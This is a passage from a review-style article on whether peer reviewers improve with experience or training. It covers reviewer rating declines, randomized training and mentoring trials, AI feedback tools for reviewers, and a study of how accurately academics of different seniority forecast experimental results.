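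The departure of poor reviewers can distort the result in either direction. Every six months the journal moved reviewers between three tiers according to their ratings, availability and punctuality, and those in lower tiers generally received fewer manuscripts. Reviewers who were declining fast therefore had fewer later reviews to be rated, which makes the average decline look too small. Reisz (2010), in *Time and experience are no friends of peer review*, quotes the study's suggestion that reviewers may deteriorate more at journals that do not monitor them.

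If a reviewer's reviews score 4, 4, 4 and 2 and the journal never invites them again, their record slopes downwards even if the 2 was bad luck. A mixed model corrects for much of this bias when invitations depend on scores that are in the data. It cannot correct for people who leave for unrecorded reasons, such as boredom. The 2009 version of the analysis also left out everyone who had reviewed only one paper, including any newcomers the journal dropped after a bad first review.

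### Whether editors became stricter

The Scholarly Kitchen also asks whether the journal's editors, who had aged as much as its reviewers, had become "grumpier graders". This is harder to rule out than the other artefacts because the model can easily adjust for an editor who is always strict, but if all the editors become stricter together, it can detect the change only by comparing newcomers with veterans in the same year.

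Suppose that newcomers in 2008 score 3.8, while reviewers who scored 3.8 as newcomers in 1998 now score 3.4. The veterans may have become worse by 0.4 points. Or editors' standards may have risen by 0.4 points, in which case the veterans are as good as ever and the 2008 newcomers are better than the 1998 newcomers were. Both explanations fit the scores and the journal's flat average equally well. Callaham and McCulloch included a curve for changes over calendar time, but no such curve can separate the two explanations without an assumption about how good each year's recruits were.

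The second explanation requires recruits to improve at the same pace as standards rise, which would happen naturally if editors judged each review against the others they were currently reading. A fairly easy test would be to remove the dates from old and new reviews and have the same editors rate them side by side. Rohmann and colleagues used this kind of masking to compare reports from before and after a training course, but Callaham and McCulloch relied on the ratings that editors gave at the time.

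Other changes at the journal may have affected all the reviewers at once. By the end of the study the average review took ten days, less than in earlier years, and reviewers in a hurry may write less.

### Less ability or less effort

If the decline is real, reviewers may have become less able or put less effort into reviewing, and Callaham and McCulloch suggest causes of both kinds. Ageing could slow reviewers' thinking or lead them to settle on a verdict too early, and what they learned in training could go out of date. Reviewers might also lose interest in a familiar task or have more attractive things to do.

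Ageing is the least supported explanation for the decline. No reviewer was followed for more than 14 years, and a commenter on Davis's article points out that many may have started in their twenties or thirties. Loss of mental ability should also speed up later in life, but longer-serving reviewers declined no faster than others. Length of service is only a rough guide to age, though, so ageing could still have affected the oldest reviewers.

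Outdated knowledge is more plausible, and it would fit the slightly better scores of younger reviewers in earlier studies. Medical Algorithms' *Scoring method of Callaham et al for quality of peer review* lists six things editors consider: comments on the study's design, on its interpretation and on the writing, and whether the review is useful to the authors, constructive in tone and sufficient for a decision. Editors record only one overall score, so the journal's ratings can't show which of these got worse. Separate scores could have helped test the explanation, because outdated knowledge should affect comments on design first, while falling effort would probably show up in the suggestions to authors.

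Most of the direct testimony concerns effort. In a comment at Retraction Watch, Callaham called motivation "the key issue" and admitted to no longer being willing to explain every concern in a review as fully as before. Callaham added that many manuscripts now fall into predictable categories. *Reviewers Get Worse Over Time*, by a computer scientist, describes a similar decline over about 12 years, mainly because of a lack of time, but also because of boredom and some loss of touch with technical detail. A reader replied that their own ability to write a good review had grown over the years. The computer scientist agreed that this was true of both of them, but said that time constraints had outweighed it. These are only personal accounts, but they show how a reviewer's judgment could improve while their scores fell.

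Reviewers in general describe a similar change. According to Callaham and McCulloch, most say that their reviews have become shorter and concentrate more on methods and larger issues, and only 25 percent think their reviews have improved. Editors may rate reviews lower just for being shorter. In the experiment by Goldberg and colleagues, nearly tripling a review's length with padding raised its rating by the equivalent of about 0.37 points on a 5-point scale. If emergency-medicine editors react in the same way, a reviewer who gradually cut reports to a third of their length could see their ratings fall as much as the average reviewer's do in about nine years, even if the shorter reports missed no flaws.

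One likely reason for reduced effort is that senior scientists take on more reviews, grants and administration. Several commenters at Retraction Watch also describe professors who pass manuscripts to students and submit the students' reviews almost unchecked. *Annals* asks reviewers to get permission before delegating, but Callaham says such requests are very rare, so some of the scores may be for reviews written by someone other than the named reviewer. It's unclear whether this would raise or lower the slopes, because one commenter says new PhD students write the most careful reviews.

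One editor who commented on Davis's article thinks that older reviewers simply become kinder. In Callaham's 1998 study, editors tended to give lower ratings to reviewers who recommended acceptance more often (a correlation of −0.34), so growing leniency could lower a reviewer's ratings. But Stelmakh and colleagues found that invited reviewers at ICML, who were generally more experienced, marked papers more harshly than volunteers and novices did.

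None of these causes explains why practice brought so little visible improvement. Part of the reason may be that reviewers lack useful feedback. Reviewers for *Annals* get more feedback than those at most journals, since they see the other reviews of the same manuscript and the editor's decision letter. They can learn from these whether colleagues agreed with them, but not whether the paper's findings were true.

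### Later studies

No later study appears to have followed individual reviewers' scores over many years, in medicine or any other field, so the result still depends on one journal and its editors' ratings. *Trends in Peer Review Metrics at the Annals of African Surgery*, by Kiilu, Munguti and colleagues, examined reviewer scores from 2017 to 2023. The records identify each reviewer, so they could in principle support the same analysis, but the study's stated aim was to describe trends at the journal and how scores related to recommendations and decisions.

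Kuznetsov and colleagues found no consistent decline in the median quality of reviews at AI conferences from year to year. The few clear changes were increases, though these may have been too small to matter. This is consistent with Callaham and McCulloch's finding that individual reviewers declined, because average quality at the journal they studied also held steady.

*Knowing What You Know* (2026) measures how often people's corrections survive in a joint human-AI system. The survival rate was 98.6 percent in a person's first week and 99.2 percent between the fourth and eighth weeks, and it stayed between 98.5 and 99.4 percent even beyond the sixteenth. The paper concludes that skill at making corrections is a stable trait that does not grow with practice. But the survival rate had hardly any room to rise, and the share of corrections that failed fell from 1.4 to 0.8 percent, a drop of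 more than 40 percent. People may have learned, or the weakest may have left early, since the comparison groups corrections by length of service and does not track each person. It also covers only weeks of practice at a narrower task than reviewing a paper, so it can't show whether reviewers slowly decline over 14 years.

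## Whether training makes people better reviewers

Training might help reviewers more than practice, even if practice alone does little. Medical journals have tried workshops, self-taught courses, written feedback from editors and mentoring by senior reviewers. In several studies, they chose at random which reviewers received the training. These studies provide stronger evidence than comparisons between senior and junior reviewers, because random assignment should make the trained and untrained groups similar in talent, motivation and background at the start.

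Most of the training was brief and produced little or no lasting improvement. An 18-week course and tools that help reviewers while they work had more encouraging results, although the course had no control group.

### The *BMJ* trial of short courses

The largest trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), randomly assigned 609 reviewers for *The BMJ* to three groups. One group attended a full-day workshop on what the journal's editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomized trial. Another received a self-teaching package by post, based on the same materials. The control group had no training.

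Everyone reviewed the same three manuscripts, the first before the training, the second two to three months after it, and the third about six months after that. The manuscripts were published reports of randomized trials on topics that reviewers from any medical specialty could follow, such as medical records. The researchers removed the authors' names, changed the titles and planted nine major and five minor errors in each. Before training, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, and the three groups performed about equally well. The table shows the later results.

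| | No training | Workshop | Self-taught package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in second paper | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Major errors found in third paper | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |
| Review quality, second paper (1 to 5) | 2.56 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Recommended rejecting second paper | 76% | 84% | 92% |

On the second paper, trained reviewers found nearly one more major error than the untrained control group, which found 2.13. That is a large relative gain, but even the best group missed about six of the nine errors. Review quality, which two editors scored on the RQI, improved less. The self-taught group scored 0.29 points higher than the control group, with a confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.44. Before the trial, the researchers had set 0.4 points as the smallest difference that would matter to an editor.

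Part of the gap arose because the untrained reviewers did worse than before. The second paper may have been harder, in which case training helped reviewers cope with it. The untrained reviewers may also have lost interest because they got no training in return for their unpaid work, although they reported spending about as long on the paper as the trained reviewers did.

In their later paper on the same trial, Schroter and colleagues examined which errors reviewers caught. In all three papers, reviewers noticed biased randomization (faulty assignment of patients to treatments) more often than any other error. Over 60 percent of those who recommended rejection reported it, compared with under 40 percent of those who did not. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context.

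Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. The effect lasted through the third paper, which 91 percent of the self-taught group recommended rejecting, compared with 74 percent of the control group. Rejection was the right recommendation for manuscripts this bad. But the trial included no sound manuscript, so it can't show whether trained reviewers had become better at telling good papers from bad ones or just harsher. They also found more real errors, which suggests that harshness doesn't fully explain the increase in rejections.

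The self-taught package's advantage over the workshop may come from who stayed in the trial. If the three groups were equal in size, the package group had about 200 members, and only 120 of them reviewed the second paper. Schroter and colleagues suspect that many of the others ignored the request because they had never opened the package. People who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who continued (an average of 2.11 compared with 2.67).

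### Whether the benefit disappeared

Schroter and colleagues concluded that the benefit was no longer apparent by the third paper. The groups did not differ significantly in review quality, and the differences in the number of errors they found were not significant after adjusting for people's first scores and the number of comparisons.

Both trained groups found slightly more errors in the third paper than in the second, but their lead over the control group narrowed because the control group improved more. If the third paper was easier, everyone's score should have risen, and the smaller rise among trained reviewers would mean they had forgotten some of what they learned. Alternatively, the untrained reviewers may have learned from the first two papers. Some participants also discovered that the manuscripts were altered versions of published articles and searched harder for errors. The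 trial cannot separate these explanations.

A later reanalysis also suggests that "disappeared" is too strong. *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review from Cochrane, an organization that collects and assesses evidence in health care, reports that trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. These figures match the third paper's when its two trained groups are combined, which makes a small effect easier to detect than testing each group separately. The difference of 0.55 errors is unlikely to be due to chance alone (confidence interval 0.20 to 0.90). A day of training probably helped reviewers find about half an extra error out of nine several months later, but it did not make their reports noticeably more useful to editors.

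### Workshops and written feedback at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*

*Annals of Emergency Medicine* tried a shorter, four-hour workshop. *Effect of attendance at a training session on peer reviewer quality* (1998) compares 39 reviewers who chose to attend with colleagues who had similar earlier ratings and had done a similar number of reviews. Over the following 20 months, there was no significant change in the attendees' ratings, how often they recommended acceptance, or how often they agreed with the editor's decision.

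Callaham and Schriger (2002), in *Effect of structured workshop training on subsequent performance of journal peer reviewers*, evaluated a more interactive version. Participants reviewed a sample manuscript in advance, then discussed its flaws, their own reviews and examples of other people's. All 25 attendees in the first of two studies had volunteered, and everyone who filled in an evaluation expected their reviews to improve. Over the next two years, the attendees' average rating rose by 0.10 points, compared with 0.11 for 25 matched reviewers who had not attended.

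Volunteers may be people who already review carefully and have less to gain. For the second study, Callaham and Schriger therefore picked 75 average reviewers at random and repeatedly invited them by email and telephone, but only 12 attended. Most of the 12 scored better on a test at the end of the workshop than at the start, but their later ratings did not improve. With so few attendees, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that neither study rules out a gain of nearly half a point, which editors would notice.

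The journal's trials of written feedback are more informative. *Effect of written feedback by editors on quality of reviews* (Callaham, Knopp and Gallagher, 2002) reports two of them. All reviewers received the other reviewers' comments and the editor's decision letter as usual, and half also received the editor's assessment of their own review. The first trial gave brief feedback to reviewers with a median score of 3 or below. Their ratings fell by 0.13 points, while the control group's rose by 0.16. The second gave fuller and more supportive feedback to reviewers with a median of 4 or below. Their ratings rose by 0.06 points, compared with 0.12 in the control group.

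The published intervals make a benefit of more than about 0.3 points unlikely in either trial, which is some evidence that written feedback doesn't help enough for editors to notice. The evidence is not conclusive, because the researchers had enough data on only 130 of the 178 people they randomized. The feedback was also only an editor's opinion, not outcome feedback, and it usually came some time after the reviewer had finished thinking about the paper.

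### Mentoring by senior reviewers

Houry and colleagues thought earlier efforts had failed because they were too brief and general. Between 2006 and 2010 they randomly assigned new reviewers at *Annals* to receive the standard written guidance either alone or with a mentor from the top 5 percent of the journal's reviewers. The mentor also reviewed each of the newcomer's first three papers, and the two were supposed to discuss the newcomer's review by email or telephone.

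The analysis covered 490 reviews by 24 mentored reviewers and 22 controls. The mentored reviewers had an average score of 3.5, and the controls 3.4. Scores fell over time in both groups. They fell faster among the mentored reviewers, but the difference in rate could easily be due to chance. The analysis excluded four people who never contacted their mentors, but including them gave almost the same results.

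Houry and colleagues argue that their confidence intervals were narrow enough to make a missed benefit unlikely, but the interval for the difference between the groups ran from −0.4 to 0.6, which includes gains larger than the 0.4 points that counted as important in the *BMJ* trial. The mentoring was also light, as newcomers contacted their mentors an average of 2.6 times over three reviews, and the mentors had no training in mentoring and no set agenda. Some of the control group seem to have had informal help too, since 7 of the 17 who answered a survey rated the mentoring they had received at the journal. The trial found no obvious benefit from this inexpensive scheme, but it provides little evidence about intensive mentoring.

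A more structured scheme produced better scores, but in a weaker study. In *A structured, journal-led peer-review mentoring program enhances peer review training*, Lyons-Warren, Aamodt and colleagues (2024) paired junior neurologists with experienced reviewers for two reviews over six months. Among the 42 who completed both assessments, the median score rose from 26.6 to 31 on a modified RQI that runs from 10 to 54.

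Several features of the study could have inflated this gain. The participants reviewed the same manuscript before and after the program, so they had a second chance to notice its problems. The three people who scored the reviews were running the study and knew which ones came after the training. The study also had no control group. About a quarter of the gain came from format, such as opening with a summary, writing separate comments to the editor and making a formal recommendation. These habits are useful, but a new reviewer could learn them from a one-page template. Comments on methods and on the interpretation of results also improved, though the modified scale, like the original RQI, does not measure whether the comments are correct.

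Stelmakh and colleagues did not compare the mentored novices at ICML 2020 with novices who had no mentor, so their study cannot settle whether training makes people better reviewers. Lyons-Warren and colleagues mention an earlier randomized study of trainees that found no improvement.

### Training people to score grant proposals

Training seems to work better when the task is narrow. In *Grant Peer Review*, Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 75 professors of public health to watch or not watch an 11-minute video about the scoring scale of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The scale runs from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor), and the middle score, 5, means "good". Academics can easily misread a 5, because in their own grading 50 percent usually means failure.

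Participants then scored four short descriptions of proposals, such as a strong proposal with at least one moderate weakness, for which the correct score was 5. Those who had watched the video chose the correct score 74 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the others. Agreement between raters, measured by an intraclass correlation, was 0.89 with the video and 0.61 without it. The untrained raters scored the weaker proposals too generously.

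Experience made no difference to accuracy, though the experienced participants had served on an average of 19 review panels and the novices on none. The experienced group rated their familiarity with the scale at 4.5 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for the novices. The experienced participants had used the scale for years without learning exactly what its numbers meant, perhaps because nobody corrected them.

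Nobody in this experiment read a proposal, however. The researchers had copied the four descriptions from the NIH definitions explained in the video, so the test measured whether people remembered a scale they had just studied. Reviewers on a real panel have the harder task of deciding whether a particular proposal's weaknesses are minor, moderate or major, and they could not learn that from the video. Sattler and colleagues call their result a best case, and cite agreement of only 0.2 to 0.4 in earlier studies of full proposals.

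### What the pooled results can show

Two systematic reviews have combined the trials. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) found five comparisons of training with normal practice, involving 616 reviewers. Four came from *Annals* and the fifth was the *BMJ* trial. Bruce and colleagues concluded that training had no impact on the quality of reviews. But they also reported a wide confidence interval and heterogeneity of 66 percent, meaning that about two-thirds of the variation between the results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Any average therefore calls for caution, since it might combine useful and useless training.

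They also judged that most of the trials had lost too many participants. For the most extreme case, the second workshop study at *Annals*, their table lists 150 people randomized and 22 analysed. If only the keenest people attend a workshop, comparing them with everyone else undoes much of the benefit of random assignment.

Cochrane searched for trials up to April 2022 and found ten, covering both journals and funders. It concluded that overall, training "may lead to little or no improvement in the quality of peer review". The table gives the separate results, with effects on review quality in standard deviations (SD) because the journals used different scales.

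| Training and what it was meant to improve | Evidence | Effect (95% confidence interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer training: errors found, out of 9 | 1 trial, 418 reviewers | +0.55 (0.20 to 0.90) | Low |
| Reviewer training: review quality | 1 trial, 418 reviewers | +0.13 SD (−0.07 to 0.33) | Low |
| Reviewer training: change in review quality | 5 trials, 258 reviewers | −0.15 SD (−0.39 to 0.10) | Low |
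| Emails about reporting checklists: share of items adequately reported | 2 trials, 421 manuscripts | +0.02 (−0.02 to 0.06) | Moderate |
| Video course: agreement on grant scores | 1 trial, 75 reviewers | +0.14 points (−0.07 to 0.35) | Very low |
| Individual feedback: change in agreement on grant scores | 1 trial, 41 reviewers | +0.18 points (−0.14 to 0.50) | Low |

The certainty ratings follow a standard system called GRADE and describe how confident researchers are in an estimated effect, not how large the effect is. Moderate certainty means that the true effect is probably close to the estimate. Low certainty means that it may be substantially different, and very low certainty means that it probably is. Researchers lower the rating when, for example, a study has too few participants, loses many of them or uses a doubtful measure. Cochrane's researchers had little confidence in most of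 the evidence on training because most studies included too few peer reviewers and lacked important information. It was also unclear whether the studies had measured review quality validly and reliably.

The confidence interval for review quality in the *BMJ* trial is fairly narrow. Scores on the RQI had a standard deviation of 0.73 points, so the upper limit of 0.33 SD equals about 0.24 points, well below the 0.4 points that matter to editors. Taken at face value, this is evidence that a short course has no important lasting effect on review quality. But the result can't be taken entirely at face value because its certainty rating is low, partly because nearly a third of the reviewers were missing from the analysis.

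The five trials that measured changes in quality also suggest that any average benefit is small, with an upper limit of 0.10 SD. But that average combines workshops, feedback and mentoring, and the separate trials of workshops and mentoring were too small to show whether either produces a useful gain. There is better reason to think that written feedback, or a single day or package of instruction, has at most a small lasting effect on ratings.

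Recio-Saucedo, Crane and colleagues (2022) read some of the same trials more favourably. In *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, they list reviewer training among the measures that worked, and credit it with a significant improvement in finding errors, recommending rejection and understanding the scoring scale. That fits the results for the second paper the *BMJ* reviewers assessed better than those for the third. Recio-Saucedo and colleagues also accept the result of the video experiment, but Cochrane's entry for a video course with 75 participants, evidently the same experiment, reports little or no effect, with very low certainty. The disagreement is mostly about which outcome to count. The video taught people the definitions on the scale, but there is much weaker evidence that it would make real panels agree.

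### An 18-week course for doctoral students

After their trial, Schroter and colleagues suggested that journals try something between a one-day workshop and a year of postgraduate study. The Peerspectives course in Berlin, which Rohmann and colleagues evaluated in 2026, is close to that. Over about 18 weeks, doctoral students in health research attended 12 hours of lectures and 12 hours of workshops. In the workshops, groups of four or five reviewed manuscripts that *The BMJ* was considering. Each student read the paper alone, one of them merged the comments into a draft, and the group revised it with an experienced editor, who then submitted it to the journal. The editors were asked to discuss the other reviewers' comments and the journal's decision with the students afterwards.

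The 78 students who completed both assessments wrote one review alone before the course and another alone after it. Their mean score on the RQI's overall item rose from 3.47 to 3.83. Forty-six students improved, 18 stayed the same and 14 did worse. The scoring was masked and the manuscripts were randomly allocated, so biased editors or easier papers are unlikely to explain the gain.

Longer reviews probably don't explain it either. The median length rose from 666 words to 784, but if the effect in Goldberg and colleagues' padding experiment depends on the proportional increase in length, the students' extra words would account for only about 0.06 points.

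The study had no control group, so it is harder to know how much the students would have gained anyway from a semester of doctoral research, or from trying harder at the end of a course they had put work into. Rohmann and colleagues point out that students who had reviewed more papers did not score higher at the start, which suggests that ordinary experience would have added little over a few months. That is reasonable, but most of the students had never reviewed a paper, and the rest had typically reviewed only two.

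Rohmann and colleagues call the improvement editorially significant. The median rose by 0.5 points, but the mean rose by 0.36, slightly less than the usual threshold of 0.4. The researchers who set that threshold used the average of seven items, not the single overall item. Calculated from the published statistics, the 95 percent confidence interval for the mean gain is roughly 0.2 to 0.5 points.

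The gain from 18 weeks of teaching is not clearly larger than the early gain from *The BMJ*'s self-taught CD-ROM package, which put its users 0.29 points ahead of the control group two to three months later. The comparison is rough because the studies used different scales and designs. The *BMJ* advantage had shrunk by the third paper. The Peerspectives students wrote their second review immediately after the final workshop and nobody tested them again, so it is unknown whether their gain lasted.

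The researchers also compared the reviews students wrote after the course with those *The BMJ*'s regular reviewers wrote of the same manuscripts. They used a non-inferiority test, which checks whether one group is at worst only slightly behind another. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen student's review would score higher than a randomly chosen regular reviewer's, counting a tie as half. Equal groups would produce a result of 0.5, and the researchers set 0.379 as the lowest acceptable result. The result was 0.36, so the test did not show that the students were nearly as good. The main difference was at the top of the scale, where 30 percent of the regular reviewers but only 6 percent of the students earned a 5. All the students scored at least 3, and 71 percent scored 4 or 5.

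This comparison shows that students who took the course still reviewed less well than the journal's usual reviewers, but it does not show that experience explains the remaining gap. *The BMJ* picks reviewers who suit the topic and have often reviewed well before, whereas the students received manuscripts without regard to their expertise.

Afterwards, the students' average confidence in their ability to review rose from 2.5 to 3.9 out of 5, but confidence is poor evidence of improvement. At *The BMJ*, 81 percent of the workshop participants who gave an opinion expected to write better reviews. At *Annals*, every attendee who filled in an evaluation expected the same, but the later ratings there didn't change.

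### Checklists and AI feedback during a review

Training is meant to change how someone reviews after it ends. A checklist or computer program can improve a review without making the reviewer any better at reviewing unaided. To find out whether someone has learned, researchers have to test that person again without the aid.

*Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* reports an experiment with COBPeer, a tool based on the CONSORT guidelines for reporting randomized trials. The researchers recruited 119 early-career scientists who had never reviewed a report of a randomized trial. After a short online course, each used the tool to check one manuscript for incomplete reporting in eight areas and for a switch in the trial's main outcome. Two specialists in systematic reviews had assessed the same manuscripts, and their assessments served as the correct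 answers. The novices with the tool were more accurate than the journals' usual peer review.

The usual reviewers, however, wrote ordinary reports without a list of nine points to check, so they may have noticed an omission without thinking it worth mentioning. The novices had both the course and the tool, and the researchers didn't test them without the tool. The result supports using novices with a good checklist to screen manuscripts for missing information. It doesn't show that the novices became better judges of research, since a fully reported trial can still have a bad design.

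Merely encouraging reviewers to use a checklist has achieved much less. In the two trials that Cochrane combined, emails reminding reviewers to check reporting guidelines raised the share of adequately reported items by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. In two trials at a Spanish medical journal, Bruce and colleagues found no clear improvement in the final manuscripts when a reviewer used a checklist, but adding a statistician as a reviewer improved them by 0.58 SD. These trials measured the quality of the revised papers, which also depends on whether authors and editors act on the comments, so they are a harder test than the COBPeer trial.

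AI programs can give more specific help. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomized trial at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference that received 11,603 submissions. When a reviewer in the feedback group submitted a review, a large language model system checked it for three common kinds of problem and posted suggestions about an hour later. The reviewer could revise the review or ignore the suggestions. The system gave feedback on more than 20,000 reviews.

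A trial of AI feedback for reviewers aimed mainly to reduce the number of uninformative reviews. According to *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), the trial showed that such feedback can make reviews clearer and better structured on a large scale. Clearer comments help authors, but a clearly written objection can still be mistaken. Reviewers also received the feedback while they could still revise their reviews, so a better final version doesn't show that they would write a better first draft next time.

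The trial's design might allow a test of learning. The organizers chose some papers whose reviews would get no feedback, so someone reviewing several papers could get feedback on one review and not on another. If reviewers learn from the feedback, their later reviews should improve even without it. A stronger test would be to withdraw the feedback system at the next conference and compare the reviewers who had used it with those who had not.

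AI systems can also supply criticisms of the research itself. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot at AAAI-26, another large AI conference, in which a system wrote complete reviews of papers in less than 24 hours. Across 5,834 survey responses, authors, reviewers and organizers preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. A reviewer who copies a correct criticism from such a system will submit a better report without any improvement in judgment, but still needs enough skill to reject criticisms that are wrong.

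*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes a small trial that would test this skill more directly. Fifty students from one laboratory would first write reviews without help. Half would then receive AI feedback while the others continued alone for the same length of time, which would separate the effect of the feedback from that of taking a second look. The researchers plan to count the major problems the students find. They would also count mistaken objections, which the *BMJ* trial did not, and changes that make a sound judgment worse. But the students with AI feedback would have it in front of them when they revised their reviews, so this trial would not measure lasting learning either.

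## Whether senior scientists predict experimental results better

A forecast of an experiment can be checked against the experiment's result, whereas most studies of reviewers depend on an editor's opinion of each review. Researchers can also put the same questions to a full professor and a first-year student.

*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) is the main study to compare forecasters by seniority. Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope, economists at Berkeley and Chicago, circulated earlier versions in 2016 and 2017. Unless otherwise noted, the detailed figures here come from the 2017 version, whose main findings match the published summary.

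### The button-pressing experiment

DellaVigna and Pope recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website that offers small paid tasks. Participants had ten minutes to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately, as fast as they could, and scored a point for each pair. Everyone received $1 for taking part. The analysis covered 9,861 people in 18 treatments, which differed in little more than one paragraph of the instructions. In one treatment, people earned an extra 4 cents per 100 points. In others, the bonus went to the Red Cross, was paid two weeks later or depended on a lottery. One treatment offered no bonus and only asked people to try hard.

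DellaVigna and Pope then invited 314 academics, mostly people who had taken part in behavioural economics conferences, to forecast the average score in 15 of the treatments. As a guide, the academics saw the results of the other three: people scored 1,521 points with no bonus, 2,029 with 1 cent per 100 points, and 2,175 with 10 cents per 100 points. Of those invited, 208 forecast all 15 results. Five forecasters drawn at random would each receive $1,000 minus a penalty for their errors. The researchers did not look at the 15 results until the academics had answered, so they could not accidentally reveal them.

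Four other groups made the same forecasts: 147 PhD students in economics, 158 undergraduates who had taken at least an introductory economics class, 160 MBA students, and 762 MTurk workers who had not taken part in the original experiment.

The main measure of forecast accuracy was the absolute error, the distance between forecast and result, averaged over the 15 treatments. The average academic was off by 169 points, or about 9 percent of the average score of 1,941. Each treatment's result is itself uncertain by about 50 or 60 points either way, because another 550 people would have scored a little differently, but it is still a much more precise benchmark than any editor's rating.

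### Rank, citations and subject expertise

Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. Compared with assistant professors, their average error was 16 points larger, and associate professors' was 24 points larger. The difference for full professors is not quite statistically significant, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 33 points worse to about 1 point better. By rank alone, then, any advantage for full professors is probably very small. After adjustment for citations, field and use of MTurk, both gaps shrink and neither is significant. The interval for full professors widens to between about 39 points worse and 18 points better, so rank itself could still bring a modest benefit.

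PhD students did at least as well as the academics. Their average error was 168 points in the 2017 version and 171 in the 2016 version, nearly the same as the academics' 169, and they ranked the treatments slightly more accurately.

Two explanations that complicate the studies of reviewers are less of a problem here: that senior people are too busy to do the job properly, and that those who take part differ from those who don't. Senior academics did not rush the survey, which took the average academic 21 minutes, and adjusting for the time taken and for whether people opened the practice task left the gaps between ranks nearly unchanged. Judging by the make-up of the invited and responding groups in the 2016 version, roughly nine in ten of the invited assistant professors took part, compared with just over half of the full professors. If the full professors who agreed were those most interested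 in the subject, that should have improved their group's average.

Citations predicted accuracy no better than rank did. The least-cited academics made the most accurate forecasts. In the 2016 version, a tenfold increase in citations was associated with about 10 more points of error, but the association was no longer statistically significant after DellaVigna and Pope adjusted for rank and field. The published summary reports only that citations do not correlate with accuracy, which is the safer conclusion.

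Subject expertise did not help either. Behavioural economists, who study the kinds of motivation in the experiment, did no better than economic theorists or psychologists. A more careful test compared each academic's forecasts on topics they had published on with their forecasts on other topics. Someone who had published on impatience but never on charity, for example, counted as an expert on the late bonuses but not on the Red Cross ones. Because this test compares each person with themselves, talent and effort cannot distort it much. Academics were about 7 points less accurate on their own topics, a difference that could easily be chance, and the data rule out an improvement of more than 9 points.

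Familiarity with the setting made no detectable difference to forecast accuracy. About half the academics had used MTurk in their own research, and they forecast no more accurately than those who hadn't. Some of the MTurk workers did the button-pressing task before forecasting, and their errors were 24 points larger than those of workers who did an unrelated task first.

The academics expected otherwise. DellaVigna and Pope asked them how many of the 15 forecasts various people would get within 100 points. They expected about 6 for themselves, which was right, and 6.7 for their colleagues. They thought the 15 most-cited academics in the study would do better than the rest, but those 15 did worse. They also wrongly expected PhD students to be clearly less accurate. A lab head who asks the most famous person available whether an experiment will work is relying on a belief that most of the profession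 shares but that was false for this task.

### Getting the size right and getting the order right

Academics' predictions had a lower absolute error than those of undergraduates, MBA students and MTurk workers. But academics were no better at predicting which treatment would work best, which is mostly what someone choosing between treatments needs to know.

The two kinds of accuracy can come apart completely. Take three of the real treatments and two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben:

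| Treatment | Actual score | Ana's forecast | Ben's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cents, whatever the score | 1,602 | 1,750 | 1,350 |
| 1 cent per 100 points to the Red Cross | 1,907 | 2,050 | 1,650 |
| 4 cents per 100 points to the worker | 2,132 | 2,000 | 1,880 |
| Average absolute error | | 141 | 254 |
| Rank-order correlation | | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Ana's forecasts are much closer to the truth, but they wrongly make the Red Cross bonus the best motivator. Ben's are all about 250 points too low but in exactly the right order. The rank-order correlation measures how well the forecast order matches the real one. It is 1 when the two orders match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when the forecast order is backwards. Ben's forecasts would be more useful to an employer choosing a scheme, and Ana's to one budgeting for the output.

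The non-academics in the study resembled Ben. A quarter of the MTurk workers gave forecasts that averaged at least 200 points too low, while almost no academics did. The table gives the results for each group and for forecasts averaged across people.

| | Academics | PhD students | Undergraduates | MBA students | MTurk workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of one forecaster | 169 | 168 | 188 | 198 | 272 |
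| Error of five, averaged | 114 | 113 | 116 | 129 | 170 |
| Error of 20, averaged | 99 | 98 | 94 | 111 | 150 |
| Error of whole group, averaged | 93 | 92 | 88 | 101 | 147 |
| Rank-order correlation, one forecaster | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Rank-order correlation, whole group | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

Random guesses between 1,500 and 2,200 would be off by 224 points on average, less than the typical MTurk worker's error. But the workers ranked the treatments as well as the professors did, so they clearly knew something about what motivates people.

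DellaVigna and Pope suggest that the online form may have lowered some forecasts, because its answer sliders started towards the low end. If so, part of the academics' advantage came from being less influenced by the sliders' starting position, or from using the three example results more sensibly, and had little to do with knowing about motivation. Effort also explains some of the gap, since adjusting for it reduced the undergraduates' disadvantage from 18 points to 12, which was no longer significant. The MBA students and MTurk workers stayed well behind even after the adjustment.

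Academic theory may have made the academics' ranking of the treatments less accurate in places. Two treatments paid the same on average, 1 cent per 100 points, but one offered a 1 percent chance of a dollar and the other a 50 percent chance of 2 cents. A well-known theory holds that people overrate small chances, and the academics' average forecast put the 1 percent lottery ahead, at 1,967 points to 1,941. In the experiment, it was behind, at 1,896 to 1,977. A companion paper, *What Motivates Effort* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018), reports that a sizeable share of the academics, whichever field they had trained in, expected this effect and others that did not appear.

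### Averaging several forecasts

Averaging the forecasts of more people improved accuracy far more than choosing people with more seniority. A single academic's forecast was off by 169 points on average, while the average of five academics' forecasts was off by 114 and the average of 20 was off by 99. The average of all 208 was off by 93, making it more accurate than 96 percent of the individual academics.

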